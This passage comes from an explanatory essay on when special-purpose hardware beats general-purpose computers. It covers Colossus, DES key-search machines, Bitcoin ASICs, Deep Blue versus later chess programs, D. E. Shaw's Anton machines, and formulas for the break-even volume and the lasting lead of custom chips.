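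The figure also depends on what counts as processing a character. Flowers, in a passage quoted by Dyalog, credited the second Colossus with 25,000 characters per second, apparently counting each of the five simultaneous tests. On that basis the laptop was 48 times faster, and the equivalent clock speed is 29 MHz. Both comparisons are between machines running different algorithms. For the chi wheels, Schüth's program started from random settings and improved them step by step, whereas Colossus tried every combination in a run.

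### When an ordinary computer drew level

On the first day of the contest, before Colossus had started on the messages, The Register reported that Colossus rivalled modern PCs at breaking codes. That claim probably came from Sale, who wrote on his website that a modern PC programmed for the same task took as long as Colossus. In ITPro's *Q&A*, he said that a "virtual Colossus" running on a Pentium II took as long as the real one.

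Both men could be right. Intel sold the Pentium II from 1997, at speeds of roughly 230 to 450 MHz. A 300 MHz model runs at a clock speed 4.7 times slower than that of Schüth's laptop, which leaves a factor of about 50 to explain. Newer processors do more per tick, but most of the remaining difference probably comes from the software. Sale's program imitated the machine, including its exhaustive search, while Schüth's only had to find the answer. According to Schüth, the simulation on Sale's website was written in JavaScript, which browsers of the time ran far more slowly than compiled code like his. If Sale used a similar program on his Pentium II, that alone could account for a factor of ten or more. With Schüth's program, the same PC might have finished in about four minutes.

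The date when desktop computers caught up with Colossus depends on the program. To match it with Schüth's program, a processor of the same design as his laptop's would have needed to run at 5.8 MHz. Personal computers reached that speed in about 1984, but their processors did much less per tick. If they needed five ticks for each one of the laptop's, they would have matched Colossus at about 29 MHz, around 1989, some 45 years after it was built. Schüth similarly guessed that Colossus would have had a real chance 20 years before the contest. Flowers's higher figure moves the date to the early or middle 1990s, and Sale's simulation moves it to the late 1990s. The largest scientific computers, which cost millions of dollars, would have overtaken Colossus at its one task much sooner, perhaps around 1970.

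### Searching for DES keys

The United States government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. DES uses 56-bit keys, so there are 2⁵⁶ (about 7.2 × 10¹⁶) possible keys. An attacker who knows a little of the original text can try keys on the encrypted version until one produces that text, which takes half of the keys on average. The tests are independent, so a million chips can search the keys a million times as fast as one.

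In 1977, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two cryptographers at Stanford University, proposed a machine to break a cipher that the National Bureau of Standards had issued. It would have a million chips, each testing a million keys per second, and would cost about $20 million. It would find a key in about ten hours on average. Officials at the Bureau thought these estimates far too optimistic, and nobody is known to have built the machine.

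In 1993, Michael Wiener of Bell-Northern Research, a Canadian laboratory, produced a much more detailed design for a $1 million machine, though he did not build it either. DES scrambles its input in 16 rounds, and Wiener gave each round its own section of the chip. Keys would move through these sections as on an assembly line, so each chip would finish one test every clock tick, or 50 million per second. About 57,000 chips would find a key in 3.5 hours on average. *Special-Purpose Cryptanalytic Devices* also lists his 1997 update, in which better chips cut the time to 35 minutes for the same money.

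Meanwhile, the security company RSA offered prizes for breaking DES messages, and volunteers attacked them with ordinary computers over the internet. The first group, DESCHALL, succeeded in 1997 after 96 days. It had up to 14,000 machines working on a given day and was lucky to find the key after trying only a quarter of the possibilities. Another network, distributed.net, needed 39 days for a second message in early 1998. That July, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine solved the next one in 56 hours. It contained tens of thousands of small search units, 24 to a chip, and each unit tested 2.5 million keys per second. (The 36,864 "chips" in *Special-Purpose Cryptanalytic Devices* appear to be these units.)

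In January 1999, the foundation and distributed.net worked together and found a key in just over 22 hours. They tested 245 billion keys per second at their peak. The special machine accounted for about 90 billion of these, and nearly 100,000 ordinary computers accounted for the other 155 billion or so.

| Search | Cost of hardware | Keys per second | Average time per key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffie and Hellman, 1977 (proposal) | $20 million | 1 trillion | 10 hours |
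| Wiener, 1993 (design) | $1 million | 2.9 trillion | 3.5 hours |
| DESCHALL, 1997 | volunteers' computers | 7 billion at peak | 2 months |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation, 1998 | under $250,000 | about 90 billion | 4.5 days |
| distributed.net's share, 1999 | volunteers' computers | about 155 billion | under 3 days |

The average times follow from the speeds, so they differ from the times in the contests, where luck also mattered.

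If the 100,000 computers cost $1,500 each, their owners had spent $150 million on them, and the special machine tested about 350 times as many keys per dollar. The true gain was probably somewhat smaller, since many volunteers had old computers or ran the program only part of the time. Better software could close some of the gap. In 1997, the cryptographer Eli Biham showed how a 64-bit processor could test 64 keys at once by treating each bit position as a separate one-bit processor. This made DES about five times faster on such machines, a large improvement for a software change but still far short of the special machine's advantage of several hundred times.

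In 2006, researchers at the universities of Bochum and Kiel built COPACOBANA from 120 rewirable chips called FPGAs. It cost about $10,000 and found a DES key in about nine days on average. It was half as fast as the 1998 machine for a twenty-fifth of the price, and its owners could reprogram it for other tasks. By the early 2020s, a single high-end gaming GPU could test keys about as fast as the 1998 machine.

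### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin, a currency started in 2009, turned a similar search into an industry. Its users record payments in blocks, and *miners* compete to add the next one. A miner takes an 80-byte summary of the block and runs it twice through SHA-256, a fixed procedure that scrambles data into a 256-bit number called a *hash*. If the hash is below a limit, the miner wins new coins. Otherwise, the miner changes a few bits of the summary and tries again. The limit falls as miners get faster, so anyone with outdated hardware soon spends more on electricity than the coins are worth.

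Miners used all four types of chip in turn within about four years. The figures here are rounded from speeds and power use that miners and manufacturers reported.

| Hardware | Hashes per second | Hashes per joule | Gain per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-core processor, about 2010 | 15 million | 0.1 million | |
| Radeon HD 5870 GPU, 2010 | 400 million | 2 million | 20 times |
| Spartan-6 FPGA, 2011 | 200 million | 20 million | 10 times |
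| Avalon, the first ASIC miner on sale, 2013 | 66 billion | 100 million | 5 times |
| Antminer S9 ASIC miner, 2016 | 13.5 trillion | 10 billion | 100 times |

The GPU was faster than the processor because it had far more arithmetic units (hundreds rather than a handful). The FPGA was slower than the GPU, but miners bought it to save electricity. Avalon's speed came from packing more than 200 chips into one box. Each chip was only slightly faster than the FPGA, but it reached that speed with larger transistors (110 nanometres, compared with the FPGA's 45) and was much cheaper to make in quantity.

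Multiplying the column gives a gain of 100,000 from the processor to the S9, but this includes six years of progress in manufacturing as well as the gain from specialisation. The last factor of 100 compares one ASIC with another, and much of it probably came from the S9's 16-nanometre transistors, consistent with Fuchs and Wentzlaff's findings. Comparing machines on sale at the same time gives a better measure of the gain from specialisation. In 2013, a good GPU cost about $400 and computed some 650 million hashes per second. Avalon's first machines cost about $1,300 but computed around 30 times as many hashes per dollar and 40 times as many per joule.

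### Why these tasks suit special hardware

All three tasks consist of simple operations on bits, for which a processor's overhead is especially wasteful. They also split into independent tests, so designers could add more circuits without planning how they would exchange results.

The tasks also stayed the same for long enough to justify building specialized hardware. The Germans changed their wheel patterns every day but kept the wheel lengths, which Flowers had built into the hardware. DES was a published standard for more than 20 years. Bitcoin's users could agree to replace SHA-256, which would make every Bitcoin ASIC worthless, but they never have.

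Finally, the tests need hardly any memory. Colossus stored the wheel patterns and a few counts and reread the message from tape on every pass. A DES search unit needs a key and a few bytes of text, and a Bitcoin circuit needs its 80 bytes and some intermediate results. The designers of Ethereum, another digital currency, deliberately took this advantage away from specialized machines. Its mining procedure, used from 2015 to 2022, kept fetching data from random places in a table of more than a gigabyte, so its speed depended mainly on memory bandwidth. In 2018 the manufacturer of the S9 sold an Ethereum mining machine, the Antminer E3, that computed 180 million hashes per second at 800 watts. Six ordinary gaming GPUs matched that speed using about the same power. For Bitcoin mining, the same company's ASICs were by then roughly a thousand times as energy-efficient as a GPU.

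## Chess and molecular simulation: special hardware against better software

Nobody has found a practical way to search for DES keys or Bitcoin hashes that is much better than testing them one by one, so a faster circuit keeps its full advantage. A chess player only has to find a good move, and there are many ways to find one. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997 with 480 chips built only for chess. Within about ten years, programs on ordinary PCs played better than it did. Special machines for simulating molecules, however, have kept a large lead since 2008.

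### A chessboard in silicon

Chess programs still follow a design that the mathematician Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. The program tries each move, each reply to it and so on to a chosen depth, scores every final position, and works backwards, assuming that both sides pick their best moves. One refinement, *alpha-beta pruning*, drops a move as soon as one reply refutes it, which roughly doubles the depth a program can reach. Another, *quiescence search*, follows captures beyond the chosen depth so that the program doesn't score a position in the middle of an exchange of pieces.

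Special hardware led computer chess for much of the 1980s. Belle, built at Bell Laboratories, was the first machine to play as well as a national master. Its successors at the top in the middle of the decade were Hitech, which also used special hardware, and Cray Blitz, a program that ran on a Cray supercomputer. Feng-hsiung Hsu then designed a move-generating chip for ChipTest and Deep Thought. Deep Thought examined about 700,000 positions per second and reached grandmaster level in 1988. Hsu's move-generating chip had some 36,000 transistors and took him about six months to design. The Deep Blue chip, which also scored positions and ran part of the search, had 1.5 million transistors and took more than three years.

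*IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes the chip's move generator as a silicon chessboard, with 64 cells that each store the piece on one square. To find a capture, the pieces of the side to move send signals along their lines of attack, and each signal passes through empty squares until it meets a piece. A circuit picks the most valuable piece under attack. That piece's square then sends signals back out in every direction from which an attack could come, and the circuit picks the least valuable attacker. A pawn taking a queen therefore comes out first, which helps because alpha-beta pruning works best when the strongest moves come early. The circuit in effect works out every capture to produce one, which would be slow in a program but takes no extra time when all 64 cells work at once.

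The chip scored positions in two stages. A fast evaluation took one clock cycle and mainly added up the value of each piece on its square. A slow evaluation took 11 cycles and scanned the board column by column for features such as weak pawns or an exposed king. Only about 15% of positions needed the slow evaluation at realistic search depths.

Thirty general-purpose processors each controlled 16 of the chips. In a search 12 half-moves deep, one processor searched the first four, all 30 shared the next four, and the chips searched the last four and the captures that followed. The software thus controlled two thirds of the depth, though it examined less than 1% of the positions, and it could follow forcing lines to about 40 half-moves. Hsu had also made the weight of each evaluation feature adjustable in software, and the team changed some weights between games of the match.

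### Positions and instructions per second

Each of Deep Blue's 480 chips needed about ten clock cycles per position, so it examined 2 to 2.5 million positions per second, and it used about one watt. Together the chips could in theory have examined about a billion positions per second, but Deep Blue sustained 200 million, or close to 40 billion per move.

According to Hsu, a general-purpose computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions to do what the chip did for one position. At that upper limit, one chip matched a computer running 100 billion instructions per second, and the whole machine matched one running 8 trillion. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, rated the chips at 3 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), or 3 trillion instructions per second, and the general-purpose part of the machine at only 1,000 MIPS. His rating of the chips implies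 about 15,000 instructions per position, which is compatible with Hsu's upper limit. Dividing the two ratings among the 480 chips and 30 general-purpose processors makes each chip equal to nearly 190 processors at this one job. Moravec's rule of thumb was that specialized hardware has about a tenfold advantage over general-purpose hardware.

Both ratings, however, measure what it would take to imitate the chips, which a PC program didn't have to do. In early 1997, Hsu's team tested a single chip that a fault had slowed to between 7% and 14% of its normal speed. It searched about as fast as the fastest commercial program on a 180 MHz Pentium Pro. At full speed, the chip would have examined 7 to 14 times as many positions per second as the PC. If the PC carried out one or two instructions per clock tick, the same chip was 280 to 560 times faster by Hsu's count of instructions. The two comparisons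 differ because the PC program used fewer instructions on each position, perhaps 500 to 2,600, than it would have needed to imitate the chip.

The extra work was useful. The slowed chip won all ten of its games against two leading PC programs. Over 40 games, some of them with several chips, Hsu's team scored 95%. Hsu warned against reading too much into this, because the PC programs had serious weaknesses that his machines repeatedly exploited.

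### Ordinary PCs catch up

Hsu left the 1997 match planning a consumer chip. He estimated that smaller transistors and a new design would allow 30 million positions per second, enough for a desktop computer to beat the champion by about 2000. PC programs became strong enough to beat the champion without a special chip. Vladimir Kramnik, who took Kasparov's title in 2000, prepared for a match against the program Fritz by using it on a laptop to check the Deep Blue games, and was shocked to find that it played better than Deep Blue had. In 2006 a later version, Deep Fritz, beat Kramnik 4–2, running on a PC and examining about 8 million positions per second, one twenty-fifth as many as Deep Blue.

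Chess players measure strength with *Elo ratings*. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%. Kasparov's rating in 1997 was about 2,850. By July 2020, the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list had reached 3,558, according to Katja Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*.

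Faster PCs account for part of this rise and better programs for the rest. Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, tried to separate the two using Stockfish, a leading free program. The 2013 version needed 32 times as much computation to play as well as the 2021 version. Over the same eight years, good PC processors became eight times faster at running Stockfish. Giving the old version eight times as much computation closed 30–50% of the gap in rating, so better software accounted for at least half of the progress. The games were short, 30 seconds or less, so the split might differ at tournament speed. Hippke also tried a much older program, Rebel 6, but it lost all 1,000 of its games, so the test couldn't measure how far behind it was.

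### A later program on earlier computers

The reverse experiment tests a hindsight algorithm directly by putting a modern program on an old computer. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) ran 10,000 games in which Stockfish 8, from 2016, played older programs and slowed copies of itself, with limits on how many positions it could search. He then converted those limits into processor speeds, and the speeds into years. Stockfish 8 matched Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS, and a 100 MHz Intel 486 from 1994 runs at about 70 MIPS. On this estimate, a home computer could have matched the champion three years before Deep Blue did, with less than a forty-thousandth of the computing power that Moravec attributed to Deep Blue's chips.

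A year later he repeated the work with more detail in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021). A rating list put Stockfish 8 at 3,302 on a processor that allowed it 17.5 million positions per move. Hippke had the program play against a copy with half the time, noted the loss in rating, halved the time again and continued down to about 4,300 positions per move. The first halving cost 14 points and the last one 335. He also collected reports of how fast Stockfish 8 ran on real old PCs. Combining the two sets of figures gives these approximate ratings:

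| Processor | Positions per second | Rating at 22.5 seconds per move | Rating at 3 minutes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 386, 33 MHz (1989) | 1,000 | 2,550 | 3,000 |
| Pentium, 75 MHz (1995) | 6,200 | 2,980 | 3,200 |
| Pentium III, 500 MHz (1999) | 127,000 | 3,250 | above 3,300 |

The rating of 3,302 comes from the faster pace, while three minutes per move is close to the pace of the 1997 match. To reach 2,850, Stockfish 8 needed to examine only about 83,000 positions per move, roughly one for every 500,000 that Deep Blue examined. A PC from about 1993 could have examined that many at the faster pace.

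Hippke's own chart gives a later date, 1997, compared with about 2006 for the PC programs people actually had. The 1997 date is hard to reproduce from his published figures, which point to the early 1990s or before. He says his matching of speeds to years before 2000 could be off by a factor of a few. A range of 1993 to 1997 is probably a fair summary, and it puts a known later program about ten years ahead of the real PC programs.

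### What the old computers lacked

The most concrete objection concerns memory. Hippke gave Stockfish a gigabyte and conceded in a comment on *Measuring hardware overhang* that this was "almost unheard of" on a 486, which typically had a few megabytes. Chess programs use memory mainly to store positions they have already examined, and Hippke reports elsewhere that the amount of memory changes Stockfish's rating by only a few points. But he was citing tests on modern computers, and a few megabytes would also have to hold the program itself. In the forum thread *The future of computer chess*, one participant argued that any real progress in software should fit into the 64 KB of program memory and 8 KB of working memory that chess computers had in the 1980s. Another replied that by the same logic there had been no progress since Turing's time, because programmers in the 1980s had better machines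 than he did. The reply seems right, because a program that needs a 1994 computer is still evidence of what software could have done in 1994, though not in 1984.

The ratings are also less certain than they look. Each depends on a chain of up to 12 comparisons of Stockfish with itself, and the steps are uneven: one halving lowered the rating by 53 points and the next by 175. Houdini 3, another leading program, rated roughly 300 points lower for the same number of positions. Matches between versions of one program also exaggerate differences. The 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish were 631 points apart in the Stockfish team's own tests, but 379 apart on a list with many programs. This error would make the old computers look worse than they were. Finally, programs earn these ratings against other programs, so 2,850 on such a list may not equal Kasparov's 2,850. Hsu's warning about his 95%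 score applies here too.

*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021) raised the harder problem that later programs contain knowledge people could only get from later computers. The Stockfish team, for example, tests changes by playing thousands of fast games and keeps the ones that help. Somebody in 1994 with the finished program could have run it on a 486, but a team with only 486s could hardly have produced it. Christiano therefore wanted to leave out opening books, tables of solved endgames and learned rules that took more computation than was practical at the time. Hippke's tests used no opening books or endgame tables, but they kept the evaluation with all its tuning, so the 1994 date shows only that running the finished program was technically feasible by then.

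### Simulating atoms

*Molecular dynamics* predicts how proteins and other molecules move. The computer calculates the force on each atom, moves every atom slightly and repeats the process. A step typically covers 2.5 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), so simulating one millisecond takes 400 billion steps. Each step needs the result of the one before, so volunteers can't divide the steps of one long simulation among their computers as they can with DES keys.

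D. E. Shaw Research, a company in New York, switched on Anton, a machine built for molecular simulation, in 2008. In *Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton*, Shaw, Dror and colleagues describe a machine with 512 identical chips, each simulating one box of space. Each chip had 32 hardwired pipelines that calculated forces between nearby atoms. Programmable cores handled the chemical bonds, moved the atoms and did part of the calculation of longer-range electrical forces. Even the pipelines were somewhat flexible, because they looked up each force in a table by distance, and researchers could change the formula by loading another table.

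An ordinary processor spent 64% of its time on forces between nearby atoms. By Amdahl's law, infinitely fast pipelines for that part alone would have made the job only 2.8 times faster. Anton's designers therefore changed the method to give the pipelines more to do. Programs usually calculate forces directly up to some distance and use a mesh of points for forces beyond it. Raising that distance from 9 to 13 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) allowed a coarser mesh. The change lengthened a step from 88.5 to 184.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor core, but shortened it from 39.2 to 15.4 microseconds on Anton. The designers also chose a way of spreading electric charge over the mesh that the pipelines could calculate. The tasks left for the programmable cores would have taken an ordinary processor only 4% of its time.

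Anton simulated a standard test case, a protein in water with 23,558 atoms, at a rate of 16.4 microseconds of simulated time per day. The fastest result from ordinary computers was 0.47 microseconds per day, on a cluster of 512 machines that used only two of every eight processor cores to avoid overloading the network. Clusters in normal use reached about 0.1. Anton was about 35 times as fast as the record and 160 times as fast as clusters in normal use. It soon completed a simulation of 1,031 microseconds. The longest one published before then covered 10 microseconds and took over three months to run.

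The company reported these results itself, but outsiders took them seriously. In C&EN's *Anton Supercomputer Proves Its Mettle* (2012), the chemist Vijay Pande said the work showed that the machine "really can do the tasks they proposed". Pande had created Folding@home, which runs protein simulations on volunteers' computers.

### Three generations of Anton

Anton 2, switched on in 2013, ran the same test case at 85 microseconds per day. Shaw, Grossman and colleagues (2014), in *Anton 2*, say this was 180 times faster than any general-purpose machine, which implies that the best of those ran at 0.47 microseconds per day, the same as the cluster record from five years before. GPUs had not beaten that record either. In 2014, four Nvidia K40 GPUs working together managed about 0.2 microseconds per day on this protein, about 1/400 of Anton 2's speed. Anton 2 had 512 chips, so it was only about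 three times faster per chip. Its main advantage was that hundreds of its chips could work together on one small molecule.

The third generation followed in 2020. *The Specialized High-Performance Network on Anton 3* (Shim, Greskamp and colleagues, 2022) includes a table that can be used to compare the chips. *The Anton 3 ASIC*, a set of slides by Adams, Batson and colleagues (2021), adds the numbers of cores and the power.

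| | Anton 1 | Anton 2 | Anton 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First powered on | 2008 | 2013 | 2020 |
| Transistor generation | 90 nm | 40 nm | 7 nm |
| Forces between atom pairs per second, per chip | 31 billion | 251 billion | 5,914 billion |
| Data exchanged with other chips per second | 76 GB | 336 GB | 696 GB |
| Programmable cores per chip | 13 | 66 | 528 |
| Power per chip | 30 W | 190 W | 360 W |

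From Anton 2 to Anton 3, the calculation of forces became 24 times faster, but the links between chips became only about twice as fast. The designers made up some of the difference by compressing the data. Atoms move smoothly, so a chip can send the change in an atom's position instead of the position itself. Together with a second compression method, this halves the traffic. The designers also moved bond calculations to a fixed circuit, because Anton 2's programmable cores had become a bottleneck for them.

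At the same time, the number of programmable cores kept growing. *Anton 3 Capabilities and Enhanced Sampling* (Mackenzie, Robinson-Mosher and de Waal, 2025) describes them as partly a "hedge against algorithmic uncertainty (including bugs)". The same paper reports that Anton 3 is up to ten times as fast as Anton 2. A full machine can simulate about 100 microseconds of a million-atom system per day, and *Anton 3* (Shaw and Moraes, 2021) claims that it was more than 100 times as fast as any other supercomputer available then.

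The fairest comparison with a GPU is chip against chip. In remarks reproduced in the forum thread *Curiosidades de hardware*, J. Adam Butts, one of the designers, said that one Anton 3 chip ran the company's simulation program about 20 times faster than an Nvidia A100. The A100 also came out in 2020 and has 7-nanometre transistors too, so the gain comes from design. Butts added that a single Anton 3 chip was faster than the whole 512-chip Anton 1 over most of the sizes Anton 1 could handle. Together, these statements suggest that twelve years after Anton 1, the best GPU might still have had only a tenth or a twentieth of Anton 1's speed on molecules of those sizes.

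Anton 3 was still in demand in 2025, when the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center invited biomedical researchers to apply to use one for free. It can simulate microseconds of motion per day in systems of several million atoms, according to Madrid (2025) in *NOW OPEN*.

### Why Anton's lead lasted longer

A chess program can skip almost any position and still find the right move, and programmers became very good at choosing what to skip. A molecular simulation has to produce the motion itself, so its programmers can choose a better mesh or a formula that takes less computation, but they still have to calculate the forces at every step, billions of times in a row. Since 2020, AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, has predicted the final shapes of many proteins without simulating the folding. Anton may have become as unnecessary as a chess chip for researchers who only want those shapes,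 but researchers who study how a protein moves still need to simulate each step.

General-purpose machines also got faster at arithmetic, but they needed faster communication to catch Anton. Anton 2 simulated 85 microseconds per day in steps of 2.5 femtoseconds, which left about 2.5 microseconds of real time for each step. A message between two computers in an ordinary cluster takes around one microsecond, and a step needs several rounds of messages. Faster arithmetic doesn't shorten that delay. On Anton 3, a message to a neighbouring chip takes 55 nanoseconds. Communication delays didn't protect Deep Blue's lead in the same way, because a chess program can run well on a single processor and gains from every improvement in it.

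D. E. Shaw Research also kept paying for improvements, building a new Anton every five to seven years with better methods in each, whereas IBM stopped after winning its match in 1997. IBM's chips might have stayed ahead for longer if it had moved to smaller transistors and copied the best ideas from PC programs. Judging from chess alone would therefore somewhat overestimate how quickly software can overtake special hardware. But few people would have paid for a chess machine when a cheap program could already beat them.

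A programmable chip may now match Anton's speed in some simulations. Cerebras, an American company, makes AI processors that each fill a whole silicon wafer, so hundreds of thousands of cores can exchange data without the data leaving the wafer. Cerebras (2024) reported that one of these processors, using software developed with three American national laboratories, ran 1.1 million simulation steps per second. That was 748 times the speed of the supercomputer Frontier and about 20% faster than Anton 3, using 7% of the power. These are the company's own figures, and the laboratories' work was on metals, where atoms interact mainly with their neighbours. Simulating a protein in water also involves long-range electrical forces, which require communication across the whole simulated space.

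## When custom hardware pays for itself

D. E. Shaw Research kept building Antons because it wanted the simulations and could afford the machines. Most organisations have to work out beforehand whether a custom chip will save more than it costs. Two short formulas cover much of this decision. One calculates how many chips are needed to recover the design cost, and the other calculates how many years ordinary chips will take to catch up.

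### The break-even number

Suppose a company pays a one-off design cost *F* and then *c* for each custom chip. Each one does the work of *s* commodity chips, which cost *g* apiece. For *N* custom chips, the company spends *F* + *cN*. Buying commodity chips for the same work would have cost *sgN*. The two sums are equal when

*N* = *F* / (*s* × *g* − *c*)

The bottom of the fraction is the saving on each custom chip. If it is zero or less, no volume is large enough.

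*Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) estimated these costs for Bitcoin chips in eight manufacturing processes. The oldest, from the late 1990s, makes 250-nanometre transistors, and the newest makes 16-nanometre ones. The commodity chip is a $400 GPU from 2012 that computes 0.68 billion hashes per second.

| | 250 nm | 16 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Design cost (*F*) | $561,000 | $6,451,000 |
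| Cost per chip, with its share of the server (*c*) | $26 | $138 |
| GPUs replaced by one chip (*s*) | 0.51 | 450 |
| Saving per chip | $180 | $180,000 |
| Break-even number of chips | 3,100 | 36 |
| GPUs those chips replace | 1,600 | 16,000 |

The newer process needs far fewer chips to break even, but only because each chip does so much work. The last row is more useful for a buyer. A miner who would otherwise buy 2,000 GPUs should choose the 250-nanometre design, because the 16-nanometre one would cost about eight times as much as the GPUs it would replace. When *s* is large, *c* hardly matters, and the custom chips pay for themselves once they replace about *F* / *g* commodity chips, which together would have cost as much as the custom design.

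### Why an old process is often cheaper

A large part of the design cost is the *masks*, the patterned plates that manufacturers shine light through to print each layer of a chip. According to Khazraee and colleagues, a set cost about $65,000 for 250-nanometre chips and $5.7 million for 16-nanometre ones. The rest goes on engineers, design software and licences for ready-made circuits, such as those that connect a chip to its memory. Chip layout software cost $20,000 a month per engineer, which was more than it cost to employ the engineer.

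When the researchers included electricity and the other costs of running a data centre, 250-nanometre Bitcoin chips became cheaper than GPUs once the GPUs would cost $610,000 in total. This is close to the $640,000 derived from the table using purchase prices alone. The 16-nanometre process becomes the cheapest choice only when the same work on GPUs would cost $5.6 billion. At that scale, 28-nanometre chips would cut the bill to about $7 million, and 16-nanometre chips would cut it to $3.3 million. The difference of $3.7 million just covers the higher design cost of the 16-nanometre chips.

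Khazraee and colleagues also give a rule of thumb, the *two-for-two rule*. A custom chip at least breaks even if the existing computation costs twice as much as the chip's design and the chip halves the cost of each operation. For example, a firm that spends $20 million on computing could instead pay $10 million for a design and $10 million to run the new chips. Most accelerators they surveyed in the academic literature would cut costs far more than twofold, so the design cost is usually the obstacle.

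Their calculation assumes a fixed amount of work, which suits a video website better than Bitcoin, where rivals' newer chips soon make old ones unprofitable. The design costs are also for chips that repeat one small unit many times, and more varied chips need more design and testing. Masks made up almost 90% of the one-off cost of the 16-nanometre Bitcoin chip, whereas Electronic Design's *The Economics of ASICs* describes them as a relatively small part of a custom chip's one-off cost. Masks also get cheaper with time, and by 2018 a 28-nanometre set cost half as much as when the process was new.

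### How long a lead lasts

If commodity chips double in speed for the same money every *d* years, they are 2^(*t*/*d*) times as fast after *t* years. They match a machine with an initial advantage of *s* when *t* = *d* × log₂(*s*). If the machine takes *L* years to build, its owner can use only what is left of that time:

lead in years = *d* × log₂(*s*) − *L*

Here *s* is how many times faster the finished machine is than the chips on sale when its designers started. If they take three years, as Hsu did with the Deep Blue chip, and ordinary chips double in speed every 1.5 years, a hundredfold advantage gives a lead of about seven years and a tenfold advantage gives about two.

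Progress later slowed. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) cites a standard benchmark on which processors became 52% faster each year from 1985 to 2005, but only 22% faster each year afterwards, a rate at which speed doubles every 3.5 years. It also cites American government price data in which performance per dollar rose by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013, a rate at which it would double every nine years.

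| Initial advantage | Doubling every 1.5 years | Every 3.5 years | Every 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | none (overtaken before completion) | 6 months | 6 years |
| 10 times | 2 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| 100 times | 7 years | 20 years | 57 years |

Slower progress in general-purpose chips most helps custom machines with a small speed advantage, because a twofold advantage was worthless when chip speeds doubled every 1.5 years. The largest numbers in the table are not realistic forecasts, since somebody would probably build a better custom machine or find a better method within 57 years. For example, Deep Blue was 25 times faster than the PC that beat Kramnik in 2006, and the formula implies that its advantage would last another seven years, but the PC already played better chess.

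### Putting volume and time together

Neil Thompson of MIT and Svenja Spanuth of RWTH Aachen University combined the two questions in one model. A buyer can have one specialised chip or, for the same money, a series of ordinary chips, replacing each after four years with a faster one. The specialised chip is the better choice if it does more work over the whole period. With ordinary chips improving at a yearly rate λ, this requires

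*s* ≥ ((1 + λ)^*T* − 1) / (*T* × ln(1 + λ))

where *T* is the number of years for which the money would pay for ordinary chips. The right-hand side is the average speed of those chips over the period, relative to the first one.

The volume determines *T*. Thompson and Spanuth assume that either kind of chip costs $50 to make. An ordinary chip's share of the fixed costs adds another $50, while the buyers of the specialised chip split a design cost of $30 million. If they buy 167,000 chips, each one costs $230, or 2.3 times as much as an ordinary chip, so *T* is about nine years. When ordinary chips improve by 48% a year, as they did in the price data for 2000–2004, their average speed over nine years is about ten times that of the first chip, so the specialised chip needs a tenfold speed advantage.

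The table compares their thresholds with the results of the simpler break-even formula for the same costs (*F* = $30 million, *c* = $50, *g* = $100). The years in brackets are the values of *T* that the thresholds imply.

| Speed-up | Simple formula | Model, 48% a year | Model, 8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 3,000 chips | 83,000 (16 years) | 15,000 (82 years) |
| 10 times | 32,000 chips | 167,000 (9 years) | 27,000 (46 years) |
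| 2 times | 200,000 chips | 1,000,000 (3 years) | 81,000 (17 years) |

The model explains why few companies built specialised chips around 2000, when even a tenfold gain needed a market of 167,000 chips. Its thresholds for slow progress are harder to accept, because they depend on buyers keeping a chip for 17 to 82 years. The simple formula instead assumes that both kinds of chip last equally long, and its threshold for a twofold gain is more than twice as high. (Its threshold for a hundredfold gain is lower, because it assumes that the buyer has enough work for a hundred ordinary chips at once.) The 8% rate may also be too low for ordinary processors. At the 22% from the speed benchmark, the model's threshold for a tenfold gain would be about 74,000 chips. Specialisation did become easier to justify, but probably by less than the fall from 167,000 to 27,000 suggests.

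The thresholds rise in proportion to the design cost. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that cost at about $80 million for the most advanced process of 2018, which would multiply the model's thresholds by 2.7. Rewriting software adds to the cost. At their estimate of $11 per line, adapting a program of 100,000 lines costs about $1 million, while adapting one the size of Microsoft Office, with 45 million lines, would cost about $500 million. The cost of rewriting also discourages people who have already switched to custom hardware from switching back.

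### Machines that arrived too late

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked Moravec whether AI researchers had really lacked access to faster computers. Moravec replied that robotics programmes had wasted a lot of effort building cheap special-purpose supercomputers for vision. Each took about five years to get the hardware and its *compilers*, which translate a programmer's text into machine instructions, working well enough to use. By then, general-purpose computers offered the same power for less money.

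The second formula gives the same result. Moravec's rule of thumb was that specialised hardware has a tenfold advantage. If ordinary computers double in speed every 1.5 years, that advantage lasts five years, so the vision machine would have lost it by the end of its five years of development. In the same exchange, Moravec assumed that the price of computing halved every year. At that rate, ordinary computers would have caught up more than a year and a half before the machine was ready.

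Moravec's own experience with the Connection Machine CM-2 was even worse, because he never got a large speedup from it. The company Thinking Machines built the CM-2 from thousands of tiny processors linked in a grid. In 1992 Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running a robot-mapping program on one with 4,096 processors. The program had to keep realigning two separate grids of data, and the processors spent so long exchanging data that he never got more than about 40 million instructions per second, while the workstation on his desk managed 20 million. The CM-2 was very good at calculations in which each point needs data only from its neighbours. For a buyer, *s* has to be the speedup on the whole job, including communication time, which was about two for Moravec's program.

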